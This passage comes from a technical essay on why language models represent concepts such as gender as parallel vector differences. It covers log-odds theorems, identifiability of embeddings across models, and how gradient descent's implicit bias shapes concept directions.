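|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6% | 4% | 54% | 36% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| royal | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0/0 |
| not royal | 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0/0 | 0.41 |
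| male | 10% | 0 | 90% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Theorem 3 of the paper concerns contexts that leave the concept open, which here are the first three rows. It assumes that in every such context, the trained model's log-odds for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender equal the base-rate value, log [P(male)/P(female)]. Under this assumption, the concept differences are parallel when projected onto the span of these contexts' embeddings.

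By the softmax identity, king − queen and man − woman have the same inner product, 0.41, with each of these embeddings. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves a vector perpendicular to all of them, so the projection removes it. The projected differences are therefore equal, which is a stronger result than the theorem.

Jiang and colleagues justify assuming equal log-odds across word pairs when concepts are independent. If gender is independent of everything else, learning that the next word is royal doesn't change the odds that it is male. A model with accurate probabilities therefore has the same male-to-female log-odds for every gendered pair, such as "king" and "queen".

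### Perpendicular concepts

Their Theorem 7 uses the same cancellation to show that certain differences are perpendicular. Take two concepts that are separated in the graph, such as gender and royalty in the table, and assume that every combination has a positive probability. Also assume that the model's probabilities are correct wherever the token in question is possible and gender is open. Fixing royalty then leaves the log-odds of "king" against "queen" at 0.41, so

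(g(king) − g(queen)) · (f(royal) − f(nothing fixed)) = 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.

The unembedding difference for gender is perpendicular to the change in the embedding when the context reveals that the next word is royal.

The result appears to hold even for concepts that are not separated. Suppose that 80 per cent of royal tokens are male, compared with 60 per cent of other tokens. Before any concept is fixed, "king" has a probability of 8 per cent and "queen" 2 per cent. In a context that fixes royalty, their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are 1.39 in both cases, so the inner product is still zero. In this model, fixing a concept eliminates some tokens and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so the odds between any two remaining tokens don't change. This agrees with the paper's simulations, in which concept differences were nearly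 perpendicular regardless of the graph, although the paper suggests a different explanation based on the lengths of the vectors.

One limitation of the model is that a context can't provide partial evidence about which of two tokens will follow. In English, "The bearded ruler was a" makes "king" more likely but doesn't rule out "queen". In the model, having a beard would have to be another concept, and since each token fixes the value of every concept, bearded and beardless kings would need separate tokens.

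Theorem 7 relates an embedding to an unembedding, but researchers more often compare two unembedding differences, such as king − queen and king − man. A corollary states that these differences are also perpendicular if each concept has the same direction among embeddings as among unembeddings. Matching log-odds don't ensure that the directions are the same. The paper lists this condition among those that can fail in real language models, along with the assumption that each token corresponds to one combination of concept values. The word "queen" violates that assumption because it can mean a monarch, a chess piece or a bee.

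### How much Theorem 3 explains

The theorem doesn't cover the contexts that people usually associate with a gender direction. "He was crowned" determines gender, so in the model the probability of "queen" is zero and the log-odds are infinite. Softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero, which is why Marconato and colleagues call softmax models inherently misspecified for text in which some sequences never occur. Jiang and colleagues address this by projecting out any component outside the span of the contexts that don't determine the concept.

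What remains depends only on the base rate. If male and female tokens are equally common, the base-rate log-odds are log 1 = 0. Each projected difference is then perpendicular to every vector in the subspace we projected it onto, so it must be the zero vector. Theorem 3 therefore gives no direction for a perfectly balanced concept, because zero vectors are parallel only by convention and don't meet Jiang and colleagues' definition of a linear concept, which requires positive multiples of a unit vector.

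With a 60:40 split, the projected difference is probably a small part of the whole, though not zero. A model that makes "king" a million times more likely than "queen" after "He was crowned" has log-odds of 13.8, compared with 0.41 for the 60:40 split that the theorem covers. The projection removes most of the component of king − queen that distinguishes texts about men from texts about women.

The theorem also has a gap among the contexts it covers. After a context that fixes "royal", both "man" and "woman" have a probability of zero. The theorem requires the trained model's log-odds for this pair to be 0.41, but their ratio in the text is 0/0, which is undefined. Training lowers both probabilities without controlling their ratio. If we keep only the contexts in which both pairs are possible, one context remains in the table, the one that fixes nothing. Parallelism is then trivial, because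 any two nonzero vectors are parallel when projected onto a single embedding. With ten concepts, 19,683 kinds of context leave gender open, but only 256 of them allow all four words.

The independence assumption is also strong. In a model with accurate probabilities, the context that fixes no concepts satisfies Theorem 3's condition only if gender is independent of all the other concepts together. The condition fails for both pairs in the example with more men among royals, where the log-odds are 1.39 for "king" against "queen" and 0.41 for "man" against "woman", but the overall base rate gives 0.49. Lemma 8 is more useful here because the two log-odds keep these values in the contexts that allow all four words. They are therefore proportional, with β of about 3.4, and the two differences are parallel as far as those contexts can determine.

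For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result. If a concept has k direct neighbours in the graph, its projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions. This bound is two dimensions with one neighbour, but 4,096 with twelve, which is the full width of many language models. They compare the result with a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which found truthfulness along several directions. The theorem's assumption implies that the projected differences are all equal, because it makes the log-odds depend on the context and not on the pair. It does this by again prescribing log-odds for pairs that the context has ruled out.

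Jiang and colleagues look further because the matching condition is restrictive and because linear structure appeared in their simulations even when they chose the dependencies and probabilities at random. They turn to their proof about gradient descent, which concerns the contexts that Theorem 3 leaves out. Training has to make an inner product very large to bring a probability close to zero, so these contexts should dominate the direction of the concept difference.

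### From geometry to language

Like the word-vector proofs, all these results leave out the middle layers. They concern only the last step of the network, and they require pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept. Many concepts that researchers study, such as whether a statement is true, have no obvious such pair.

Other latent-variable models relax some of the assumptions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) criticises a model by Kiho Park and colleagues for covering only binary concepts, and other models for treating text as continuous. It proposes that hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token, and derives what it calls a linear property of the embeddings. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) relates embeddings linearly to the log-probability of each value of a concept, given the context. This suits partial evidence better, since a beard can make "male" 90 per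 cent likely but not certain.

Under Lemma 8, the differences between gendered word pairs are exactly parallel only if the log-odds of each pair equal e(x) times a constant for that pair, where e(x) is the amount of evidence about gender in context x and is the same for all pairs. The lemma can't explain why English should come close to meeting this condition. The attribute model of word co-occurrence makes a similar assumption, that gender affects the neighbouring words in the same way whether or not the person is royal. Marconato and colleagues suspect that parallel differences reflect regularities in what people write, but they leave open why linear properties emerge, "if they do at all".

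The regularities that produce linear structure may be coarser than exact odds. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* uses a table that records whether a word ever follows a given context in the training text, but not how often. The paper builds on a 2024 proof that this table determines the geometry of the embeddings and unembeddings in well-trained models. If this holds for real models, a gender direction depends less on how strongly a context favours "king" over "queen" than on which contexts are never followed by one of the two words.

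## Whether models with the same predictions share the same linear structure

The log-odds theorems concern one model at a time, but researchers find linear concepts in many language models. One possible reason is that developers trained all these models with similar optimisers, which tend to reach similar solutions. Another is that the models all make roughly the same predictions. If next-token probabilities determine which concepts are linear, any training method that gets the probabilities right will produce the same linear concepts, whichever optimiser it uses.

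Identifiability is the extent to which a model's output distribution determines its internal representations. A neural network's individual parameters are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Embeddings can vary much less without changing the outputs.

### Equal probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models that have d-dimensional embeddings and match each other in the probability they give every token in every context. They prove that a single invertible matrix A converts all of one model's embeddings into the other's, so f′(x) = A f(x).

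The proof uses the softmax identity. Choose d + 1 tokens, and let the rows of a matrix L be the differences between the first token's unembedding and those of the other d. Let L′ be the same matrix for the second model. Then L f(x) and L′ f′(x) are the same list of d log-odds, because the two models give the same probabilities. So f′(x) = L′⁻¹ L f(x), and the matrix L′⁻¹ L is the same for every context.

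This requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The condition is easy to meet. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, and randomly chosen unembeddings satisfy the condition with probability 1.

If the embeddings also span the whole space, the inverse transpose of A converts the unembedding differences, which keeps every log-odds the same. Suppose A turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). Its inverse transpose turns (a, b) into (a, b − a). The embedding (2, 1) from the imaginary model becomes (3, 1), and five tokens change as follows:

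| Token | Unembedding, model 1 | Unembedding, model 2 | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| queen | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| man | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | 1 |
| woman | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| kings | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In model 1, king − queen is (1, −1) and man − woman is (2, −2). In model 2 they are (1, −2) and (2, −4), which are still parallel. But the number difference, king − kings, changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and its angle with king − queen changes from 90 degrees to 63.

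Two models that make the same predictions must agree on the parallelism of two concept differences only when it is exactly 1 or −1. An invertible matrix can turn any two non-parallel vectors into any other non-parallel pair, so two concept differences with a parallelism of 0.95 in one model could be perpendicular in the other. The angle between two different concepts can also differ between such models. Jiang and colleagues' result that a change in the embedding is perpendicular to an unembedding difference must hold in both models if it holds in one, because the inner product of the two determines log-odds. Their corollary about two unembedding differences can hold in one model and fail in the other.

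### Models of different widths

Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires both models to have the same number of dimensions. Marconato and colleagues remove this requirement and the diversity condition. They define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions in which its embeddings and unembeddings can affect the log-odds, which is the dimension of the subspace N from Lemma 8. It is also the rank of the table of log-odds, with a row for each context and a column for each token. Models with the same probabilities have the same table, so they must have the same effective complexity, even if they have different numbers of dimensions.

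Their Theorem 5 covers models of any width. Two models assign the same probabilities if and only if, once the components that don't affect predictions are removed, invertible linear maps convert one model's embeddings and unembedding differences into the other's and preserve their inner products. They call this relation extended linear equivalence.

The discarded components can take any value. If the two-dimensional model above is given a third coordinate that is zero in every embedding, the third coordinates of the unembeddings have no effect on its predictions, so king − queen could be (1, −1, 4) and man − woman (2, −2, −4). Their parallelism is then −0.58 in the full space but still 1 in the first two dimensions. In general, equivalent models share parallelism inside N but not necessarily outside it (Theorem 15).

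### Relations that are linear in all models or none

Marconato and colleagues' main result concerns relations, such as the one between "Rome" and "Italy" in "Rome is the capital of Italy". Take a text s and a query q, such as "is the capital of". The model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix B and a vector b such that

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b for every text s,

at least in the directions that distinguish the possible replies. For such a query, reading the extra words has the same effect on the embedding as one fixed linear step.

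Theorem 14 shows that if one model represents a query linearly, so does every model with the same probabilities, provided that the relevant directions all affect predictions. When the diversity condition holds and the equation holds in all directions, the proof takes one line. Substituting f′ = A f gives

f′(s followed by q) = A B A⁻¹ f′(s) + A b,

so the second model uses the matrix A B A⁻¹ in place of B.

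The result extends to linear probes. If q is "Is the text written in English?", a probe on f(s) can compute the log-odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would assign after the question. The proviso requires the probe's direction to also influence the model's prediction for the word immediately after s. This is plausible for the question about English, since English texts usually continue in English, but less plausible for a question about the number of letters in the text. If the direction doesn't influence the next-word prediction, another model with the same predictions could distort it arbitrarily.

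### From equivalent models to concepts

So far the theorems compare models with each other and make no reference to concepts. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish statistical identifiability, where repeated training gives the same representation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the hidden factors that produced the data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* aims for a structural result. It assumes that the context and the next token are independent of each other once the hidden concepts behind them are known. The paper concludes that

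f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the list in brackets has one entry for each combination c of concept values. The embedding is thus a linear function of the log-probabilities that the context gives to the concepts.

The simplest case shows where this comes from. Suppose gender is the only concept, "king" occurs only with the value male and "queen" only with female. Then p(king|x) = p(king|male)·p(male|x), and likewise for "queen", so

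log [p(king|x) / p(queen|x)] = log [p(male|x) / p(female|x)] + a constant.

A context that makes "male" 90 per cent likely has concept log-odds of 2.2, and one that makes it 99 per cent likely has 4.6. The second context shifts the embedding about twice as far from neutral.

The equation fails for a word like "doctor", which occurs with both genders. Its probability is a sum of two terms, and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. The theorem has a correction term for this, which vanishes under three conditions besides diversity:

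- The context and the next token together almost determine all the concepts.
- The tokens used in the diversity condition imply nearly the same distribution over concepts.
- Given the context, switching from one of these tokens to another changes the log-probability of each combination of concepts by at most a small number δ.

The paper describes these assumptions as mild, but the condition on δ looks severe. By Bayes' rule, the change equals the two tokens' log-odds given the concepts minus their log-odds given the context. If this change is at most δ for every combination, the tokens' log-odds can differ by at most 2δ between any two contexts that share a possible combination. As δ approaches zero, the log-odds that the embedding is meant to encode stop varying. The paper's explanation limits the condition to "relevant" combinations, which would avoid the problem, but the correction term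 sums over every combination that can produce the token.

In the paper's simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when the data contained more observed variables and so determined the concepts more fully. For each of 27 binary concepts in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, the paper also computed a concept difference and trained a probe. Each probe aligned with its own concept's difference much more than with the others. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a probe should align anyway with a difference computed from the pairs it was trained on, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

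### Nearly equal probabilities

Two trained models never predict exactly the same probabilities. A model's width limits the distributions it can express, and softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. So the theorems matter in practice only if nearly equal predictions give nearly equivalent embeddings.

Roeder and colleagues tested this with canonical correlation, which finds the linear transformations that best match two sets of vectors. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other. For networks trained on image patches, the mean correlation rose during training and was higher with more data and with larger networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layer's representations were more strongly correlated than those of three earlier layers.

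However, such convergence is not guaranteed in general. KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, here equals the extra cross-entropy the second model would have on text generated by the first. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the two models' embeddings are far from linearly related.

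Two models can make nearly the same predictions, as measured by KL divergence, without sharing the same linear structure, because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outcomes. Suppose two softmax image classifiers both recognise a photograph of a cat with near certainty. One gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁵ and "truck" 10⁻⁹, and the other swaps these probabilities. The swap adds only about 0.00009 to the KL divergence, but the log-odds of "dog" against "truck" are 9.2 in one model and −9.2 in the other. Nielsen and colleagues construct such pairs of models by changing which labels are neighbours in the representation space. As they lengthened the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

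Training a classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave a similar result. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the two runs was only 0.55. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. These networks had only two-dimensional embeddings, which forces the ten categories into some order around the origin. The KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so this example shows that equally good models can differ, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions do.

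*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee using a different distance, the root mean square difference between the two models' centred logits. If a concept is linearly encoded in one model, a linear probe on the other can recover it with an error at most proportional to the square of this distance. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

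Nielsen and colleagues also trained "student" networks to copy a "teacher" that had learned to recognise a bird's class and an attribute such as its crest colour. Students that minimised KL divergence classified the birds about as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their embeddings recovered the attributes barely more often than chance (3 per cent). When students were instead trained to minimise the absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's, probe accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. These students also ended up with a smaller KL divergence, so their closer match to the teacher's predictions may explain some of the difference. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn to classify well without keeping its teacher's linear representation of an attribute.

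Ordinary language-model training has the same weakness as KL divergence because its cross-entropy loss barely constrains the log-odds between two implausible words, such as "king" and "queen" after "Two plus two equals".

### Earlier layers

Nelson and colleagues extend identifiability to layers before the last. Suppose training fixes the network's outputs, and the map from some layer to these outputs stretches or shrinks local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then that layer's representations match between training runs up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Within that error, the angles between directions would match, as well as which directions are parallel. But the error grows quickly, since the square root is already 0.14 when L is 0.01 and is 1.7 when L is 1.

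The paper acknowledges that the condition is difficult to test, but notes that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. It is unclear whether the later layers of a large language model preserve distances well enough to meet the condition. They may not, because predicting the next word means discarding much of the information in the earlier layers.

### Why the first model is linear

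Identifiability theorems hold for any distribution, including one under which no concept has a direction. For example, no model that reproduces the earlier table with the statue can have parallel differences for its two word pairs in the subspace that affects predictions, so the "none" case of "all or none" applies. Marconato and colleagues say that their work addresses the ubiquity of linear properties, not their origins. Their theorems can explain why a linear concept found in one model also appears in others, but the linearity in the first model must come from regularities in the text or from training.

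Trained models also have more in common than equal predictions require. Researchers often plot representations along their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and find that the same change in a concept shifts different representations in parallel directions. Marconato and colleagues point out that large variation outside the subspace that affects predictions would dominate such plots and hide this pattern, so that variation must be small in practice. They suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, which would leave nothing outside the subspace, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some models over others that make the same predictions.

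The diversity condition can't be the whole answer, because measured parallelism is usually below 1, and models with the same predictions can differ in how far below 1 it is. Gradient descent could have produced a model with the same predictions in which the same difference vectors look unrelated.

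## How gradient descent aligns concept directions

Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to find a model whose concept differences are parallel, among the many models that make the same predictions. Their proof relies on a theorem about a much simpler task, separating two classes of points with a flat boundary.

### Which boundary gradient descent finds

Let x₁, …, x_N be the points, with the signs of one class flipped so that a weight vector w classifies every point correctly when all the inner products w·xₙ are positive. Logistic regression minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−w·xₙ)) over w. If some w classifies every point correctly, the sum has no minimum, because lengthening that w always brings the sum closer to zero. Gradient descent therefore lengthens w forever. Usually many directions separate the points, and the sum tends to zero along each of them.

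Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that w always ends up pointing in the max-margin direction. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The starting point doesn't matter, and neither does the step size if it is small enough. The theorem also covers the exponential loss exp(−w·xₙ), and a version with several classes covers softmax with cross-entropy.

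Each point pulls w towards itself with a strength of about exp(−w·xₙ). If w·xₙ is 10 for one point and 20 for another, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. As w grows, nearly all its movement comes from the points closest to the boundary. So w approaches a positive combination of those points alone, which is the property that characterises the max-margin direction.

After t training steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction has shrunk only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues found that the weights in the last layer of an image classifier grew similarly slowly. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the length of those weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error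 rate on new images still fell, from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent.

### The same two points for every word pair

In Jiang and colleagues' model of text, let w₁ be the embedding of a context that fixes only "male", w₀ the embedding of one that fixes only "female", and Δ the difference g(king) − g(queen). After the male context, "queen" has zero probability, so training keeps raising Δ·w₁, the log-odds of "king" over "queen". After the female context, "king" has zero probability, so training keeps lowering Δ·w₀.

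This is a classification problem in which the two embeddings are the data points and Δ is the weight vector. The difference g(man) − g(woman) has to separate the same two points, and so does the difference for every other gendered pair. If gradient descent always finds the max-margin direction, all these differences must be parallel.

Theorem 4 of the paper makes this precise. It keeps the embeddings fixed and minimises the sum, over all word pairs that differ in the concept, of

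exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀).

With a suitable step size, the parallelism of any two differences tends to 1. The proof is short because each word pair contributes a separate term, so Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to each pair individually.

Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (0, 1). Then ŵ is the shortest vector whose first coordinate is at least 1 and whose second is at most −1, which is (1, −1), the same as w₁ − w₀. If w₁ is (2, 0) instead, a first coordinate of 0.5 is enough, and ŵ is (0.5, −1). The word pairs still converge to a common direction, but its cosine similarity with w₁ − w₀, now (2, −1), is only 0.8.

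The theorem requires only that w₁ and w₀ differ, which isn't quite sufficient. If w₁ is (1, 0) and w₀ is (2, 0), no vector has a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other. The first coordinate of every difference then converges to −0.23, and the second keeps its initial value. Random embeddings are almost never parallel like this, so the exception hardly matters in practice.

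A bigger problem is that alignment is slow. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a random starting vector is perpendicular to both embeddings. The loss doesn't depend on that part, so training never removes it and can only make the shared part longer. Suppose king − queen and man − woman both start with length 3, perpendicular to each other and to the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). With very small steps, each difference gains a component log(1 + t)·(1, −1), where t is the number of steps times the step size.

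| t | Loss per word pair | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.98 |

The differences don't reach a parallelism of 0.99 until t is about 1.5 billion, but if they start with length 0.3, they pass that level by t = 10. The vectors' initial length strongly affects how parallel the differences are when training stops, but it doesn't affect the limit.

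### Training the embeddings as well

In a real model the embeddings change too. Jiang and colleagues first consider two vectors u and v with the loss exp(−u·v). Each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v therefore grows without changing direction, and the difference u − v shrinks. If u starts at (1, 0) and v at (0, 1), then by the time the sum has doubled and the difference has halved, u is (1.25, 0.75) and v is (0.75, 1.25). Their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.88, and it approaches 1 as training continues.

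Theorem 5 extends this to the full set of word pairs. When training adjusts both the embeddings and the unembeddings, the unembedding differences become parallel to one another and to w₁ − w₀. The theorem assumes that the two embeddings and all the unembedding differences start out perpendicular to one another and equal in length. By symmetry, every word pair then has the same loss at every step, and the mismatch in the example with w₁ = (2, 0) can't occur.

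Jiang and colleagues think the assumption is unnecessary, since the vectors in their simulations aligned without it. They add that random vectors in many dimensions nearly satisfy it. The proof needs exact symmetry, so it doesn't cover vectors that are only nearly perpendicular. The conclusion is still plausible for them, because every update adds positive multiples of the word-pair differences to w₁ and subtracts positive multiples of them from w₀. The part of w₁ − w₀ that grows is therefore a combination of those differences, whatever the starting lengths.

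This match between embedding and unembedding directions is also the condition that was missing from Jiang and colleagues' corollary about perpendicular concepts.

### Words that follow and words that never do

Jiang and colleagues' subproblem includes only probabilities of zero. In real text, most contexts allow several next words, with different frequencies. In an example from Thrampoulidis (2024), *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" may follow "She is excellent at her role as a", but "run" will not. He keeps the embeddings fixed, trains the unembeddings on the observed frequencies, and shows that gradient descent treats words that may follow a context differently from words that will not.

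Suppose "king" follows "The ruler of a kingdom is a" 60 per cent of the time, "queen" 40 per cent, and "table" never. The score of "king" minus the score of "queen" converges to log(60/40), or 0.41, while the score of either word minus the score of "table" grows without limit. The unembedding matrix therefore has two parts. One part stays finite and reproduces the log-odds of the words that occur. The other lies in a perpendicular subspace and keeps growing, and its direction converges to the one that maximises the margin between words that occur and words that don't.

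This result combines the log-odds and gradient descent explanations. The finite part contains the log-odds that must be proportional for king − queen and man − woman to be exactly parallel. As the other part grows, irregularities in these log-odds affect the angle between the two differences less and less. In the limit, the directions depend on which words ever follow which contexts, not on how often they do.

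Two conditions have to hold. Some choice of unembeddings must reproduce all the observed log-odds exactly, and a single direction must separate the words that occur from those that don't in every context at once, without changing those log-odds. Thrampoulidis proves that both hold if the model has more dimensions than there are distinct contexts and the embeddings are linearly independent. A language model has a few thousand dimensions and trains on billions of contexts, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The conditions could still hold, because they don't require that many dimensions.

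### How missing words shape the geometry

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) also let the embeddings vary freely. They add a small penalty on the squared lengths of all the vectors and study the best solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. They use this limit as a stand-in for long training by gradient descent. The equivalence has been proved for some simpler problems, but Zhao and colleagues call it a heuristic here.

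The scores again split into a finite part that contains the log-odds and a growing part that depends only on which words follow which contexts. So two contexts with the same set of possible next words end up with embeddings in the same direction, even if the words' frequencies differ between the contexts. The penalty also determines the angles between concept differences that aren't parallel, which predictions alone don't determine. Of all the embeddings and unembeddings that produce the same scores, those with the smallest total squared length differ only by a rotation, which preserves angles.

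The paper approximates the limiting directions of the vectors by factoring a table. The table has a row for each word and a column for each context, with a 1 if the word ever follows the context and a 0 if not, and each column's average is subtracted before factoring. A simple test can confirm that the factors give the exact directions, as they do in the following cases, which use only the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman".

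- Four contexts fix one concept each, so that the possible next words are king or man, queen or woman, king or queen, and man or woman. The words end up at the corners of a square, with "king" opposite "woman". The parallelism of king − queen and man − woman is 1.
- Four contexts fix both concepts, so that only one word can follow each. The words end up at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. King − queen and man − woman are opposite edges, which are perpendicular, so the parallelism is 0.
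- With all eight contexts, the words have these coordinates, up to rotation and overall scale:

| Word | Gender | Royalty | Gender × royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| queen | −0.66 | 0.66 | −0.5 |
| man | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.5 |
| woman | −0.66 | −0.66 | 0.5 |

The differences are (1.32, 0, 1) for king − queen and (1.32, 0, −1) for man − woman, and their parallelism is 0.27. The last column is the same kind of product that spoiled the analogies in word vectors computed from raw co-occurrence ratios.

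These eight contexts, plus one that leaves everything open and doesn't affect the limit, are all the contexts in Jiang and colleagues' model when it has two concepts. Their Theorem 4 uses only two of them. If Zhao and colleagues' limit describes gradient descent, the alignment in that subproblem doesn't hold in the full problem, at least when the model has a dimension available for the third coordinate. A model with only two dimensions could satisfy all eight contexts by placing the words at the corners of a square, which makes the differences parallel. In the simulations where Jiang and colleagues found nearly perfect linear structure, the vectors had no more dimensions than there were concepts.

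Jiang and colleagues recognise that concepts can interfere with each other. In their three-concept example, training on a limited set of contexts makes the direction of the second concept depend on the value of the first. They say that a larger set of contexts separates the two.

The tetrahedron is a problem for the theory because most long passages occur only once in the training text, so only one word follows each of them. If each passage had its own freely trained vector, training would tend to push all words apart equally, and there would be no gender direction. A transformer's shared weights prevent this because they tend to give similar passages similar embeddings. If linear structure in language models depends on this sharing, theories that give each passage a free vector omit an essential part of the explanation.

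Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on small transformers. One had four layers, 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of 104 words. They trained it on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from simple children's stories until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The similarities between its vectors closely resembled the predicted ones. For example, the embeddings of "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" were nearly aligned, and verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar unembeddings. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 unedited stories gave a similar match with the approximate recipe. These comparisons support the idea that missing words shape the geometry, but they don't test whether concept differences are parallel. Zhao and colleagues suggest word analogies for further research.

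### From the limit to real training

Large language models don't come close to the limit these theorems describe. Zhao and colleagues say that state-of-the-art models don't reach the lowest possible loss and probably have too few parameters to do so. Many models also rescale the embedding to a standard length just before the prediction, so it can't grow without limit as it does in Theorem 5. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why the embeddings in their transformers grew more slowly than in their simplified model.

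Jiang and colleagues reply that they aimed only to identify a part of the training problem that favours linear representations. They consider this part important because a loss written in terms of unembedding differences omits little, and because near-zero probabilities should dominate the direction of those differences. For these probabilities to dominate, contexts must often make one value of a concept nearly impossible, but neither exact zeros nor infinite training is required.

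A testable consequence of this account is that concepts the context usually determines should have more parallel differences than concepts it only makes more or less likely. A French sentence makes most English words very unlikely to come next, whereas a gloomy sentence makes "good" less likely than "bad" without ruling it out. Language should therefore have a more consistent direction than sentiment, other things being equal.

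Real training can also use a different optimiser. Soudry and colleagues found that neither momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, nor random batches of data changed the direction that gradient descent approached. Step sizes can affect how fast it approaches that direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studies variable step sizes. Soudry and colleagues report that normalising the gradient reduces the error at a rate of log(t)/√t, far faster than 1/log t.

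But developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its variants, which adjust the step size separately for each coordinate. On a small dataset where Soudry and colleagues had stretched one coordinate by a factor of 20, gradient descent approached the max-margin direction, but Adam hadn't reached it after two million passes through the data. Adjusting the step sizes separately can change the direction. For example, if an optimiser moved every coordinate at the same speed, with w₁ = (2, 0) and w₀ = (0, 1), the differences would grow along (1, −1) instead of (0.5, −1).

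Thrampoulidis leaves open the case of Adam for next-token prediction and points to work on ordinary classification. One paper he cites, by Shuo Xie and Zhiyuan Li in 2024, relates the variant AdamW to a limit on the largest weight instead of on the length of the weight vector. This matters because Theorem 4 needs the best direction to be unique. Only one direction has the largest margin when the length is fixed, but several may when the largest coordinate is fixed instead. In the same example, every vector (a, −1) with a between 0.5 and 1 has the same margin. The difference vectors of two word pairs could then solve the same classification problem equally well without being parallel.

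Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that the alignment was similar when they repeated their simulations with Adam. This makes their conclusion more relevant to real language models, but it also means something other than convergence to the max-margin direction may have produced the alignment.

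## When in training concept directions align

The max-margin theorems predict that parallelism approaches 1 if training continues forever, but in Yang and colleagues' image network it rose, fell and then levelled off well below 1. Real models are also trained for a finite time, so we need to know the parallelism when training stops. Predicting it requires a theory of the whole course of training, and such theories exist for networks simple enough to solve exactly.

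### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation, then multiplies the result by W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but the extra layer changes how the network learns. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves the equations for training such a network on squared error, starting from small random weights.

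Their example is a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into patterns, called modes, each with a strength. The mode common to all four items has strength 2.65, the mode that separates animals from plants has strength 1.73, and the two modes that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose each have strength 1.

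If the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode independently, along an S-shaped curve. A mode of strength s that starts at a small size ε comes within ε of its final size after a time of about

(1/s) · log(s/ε).

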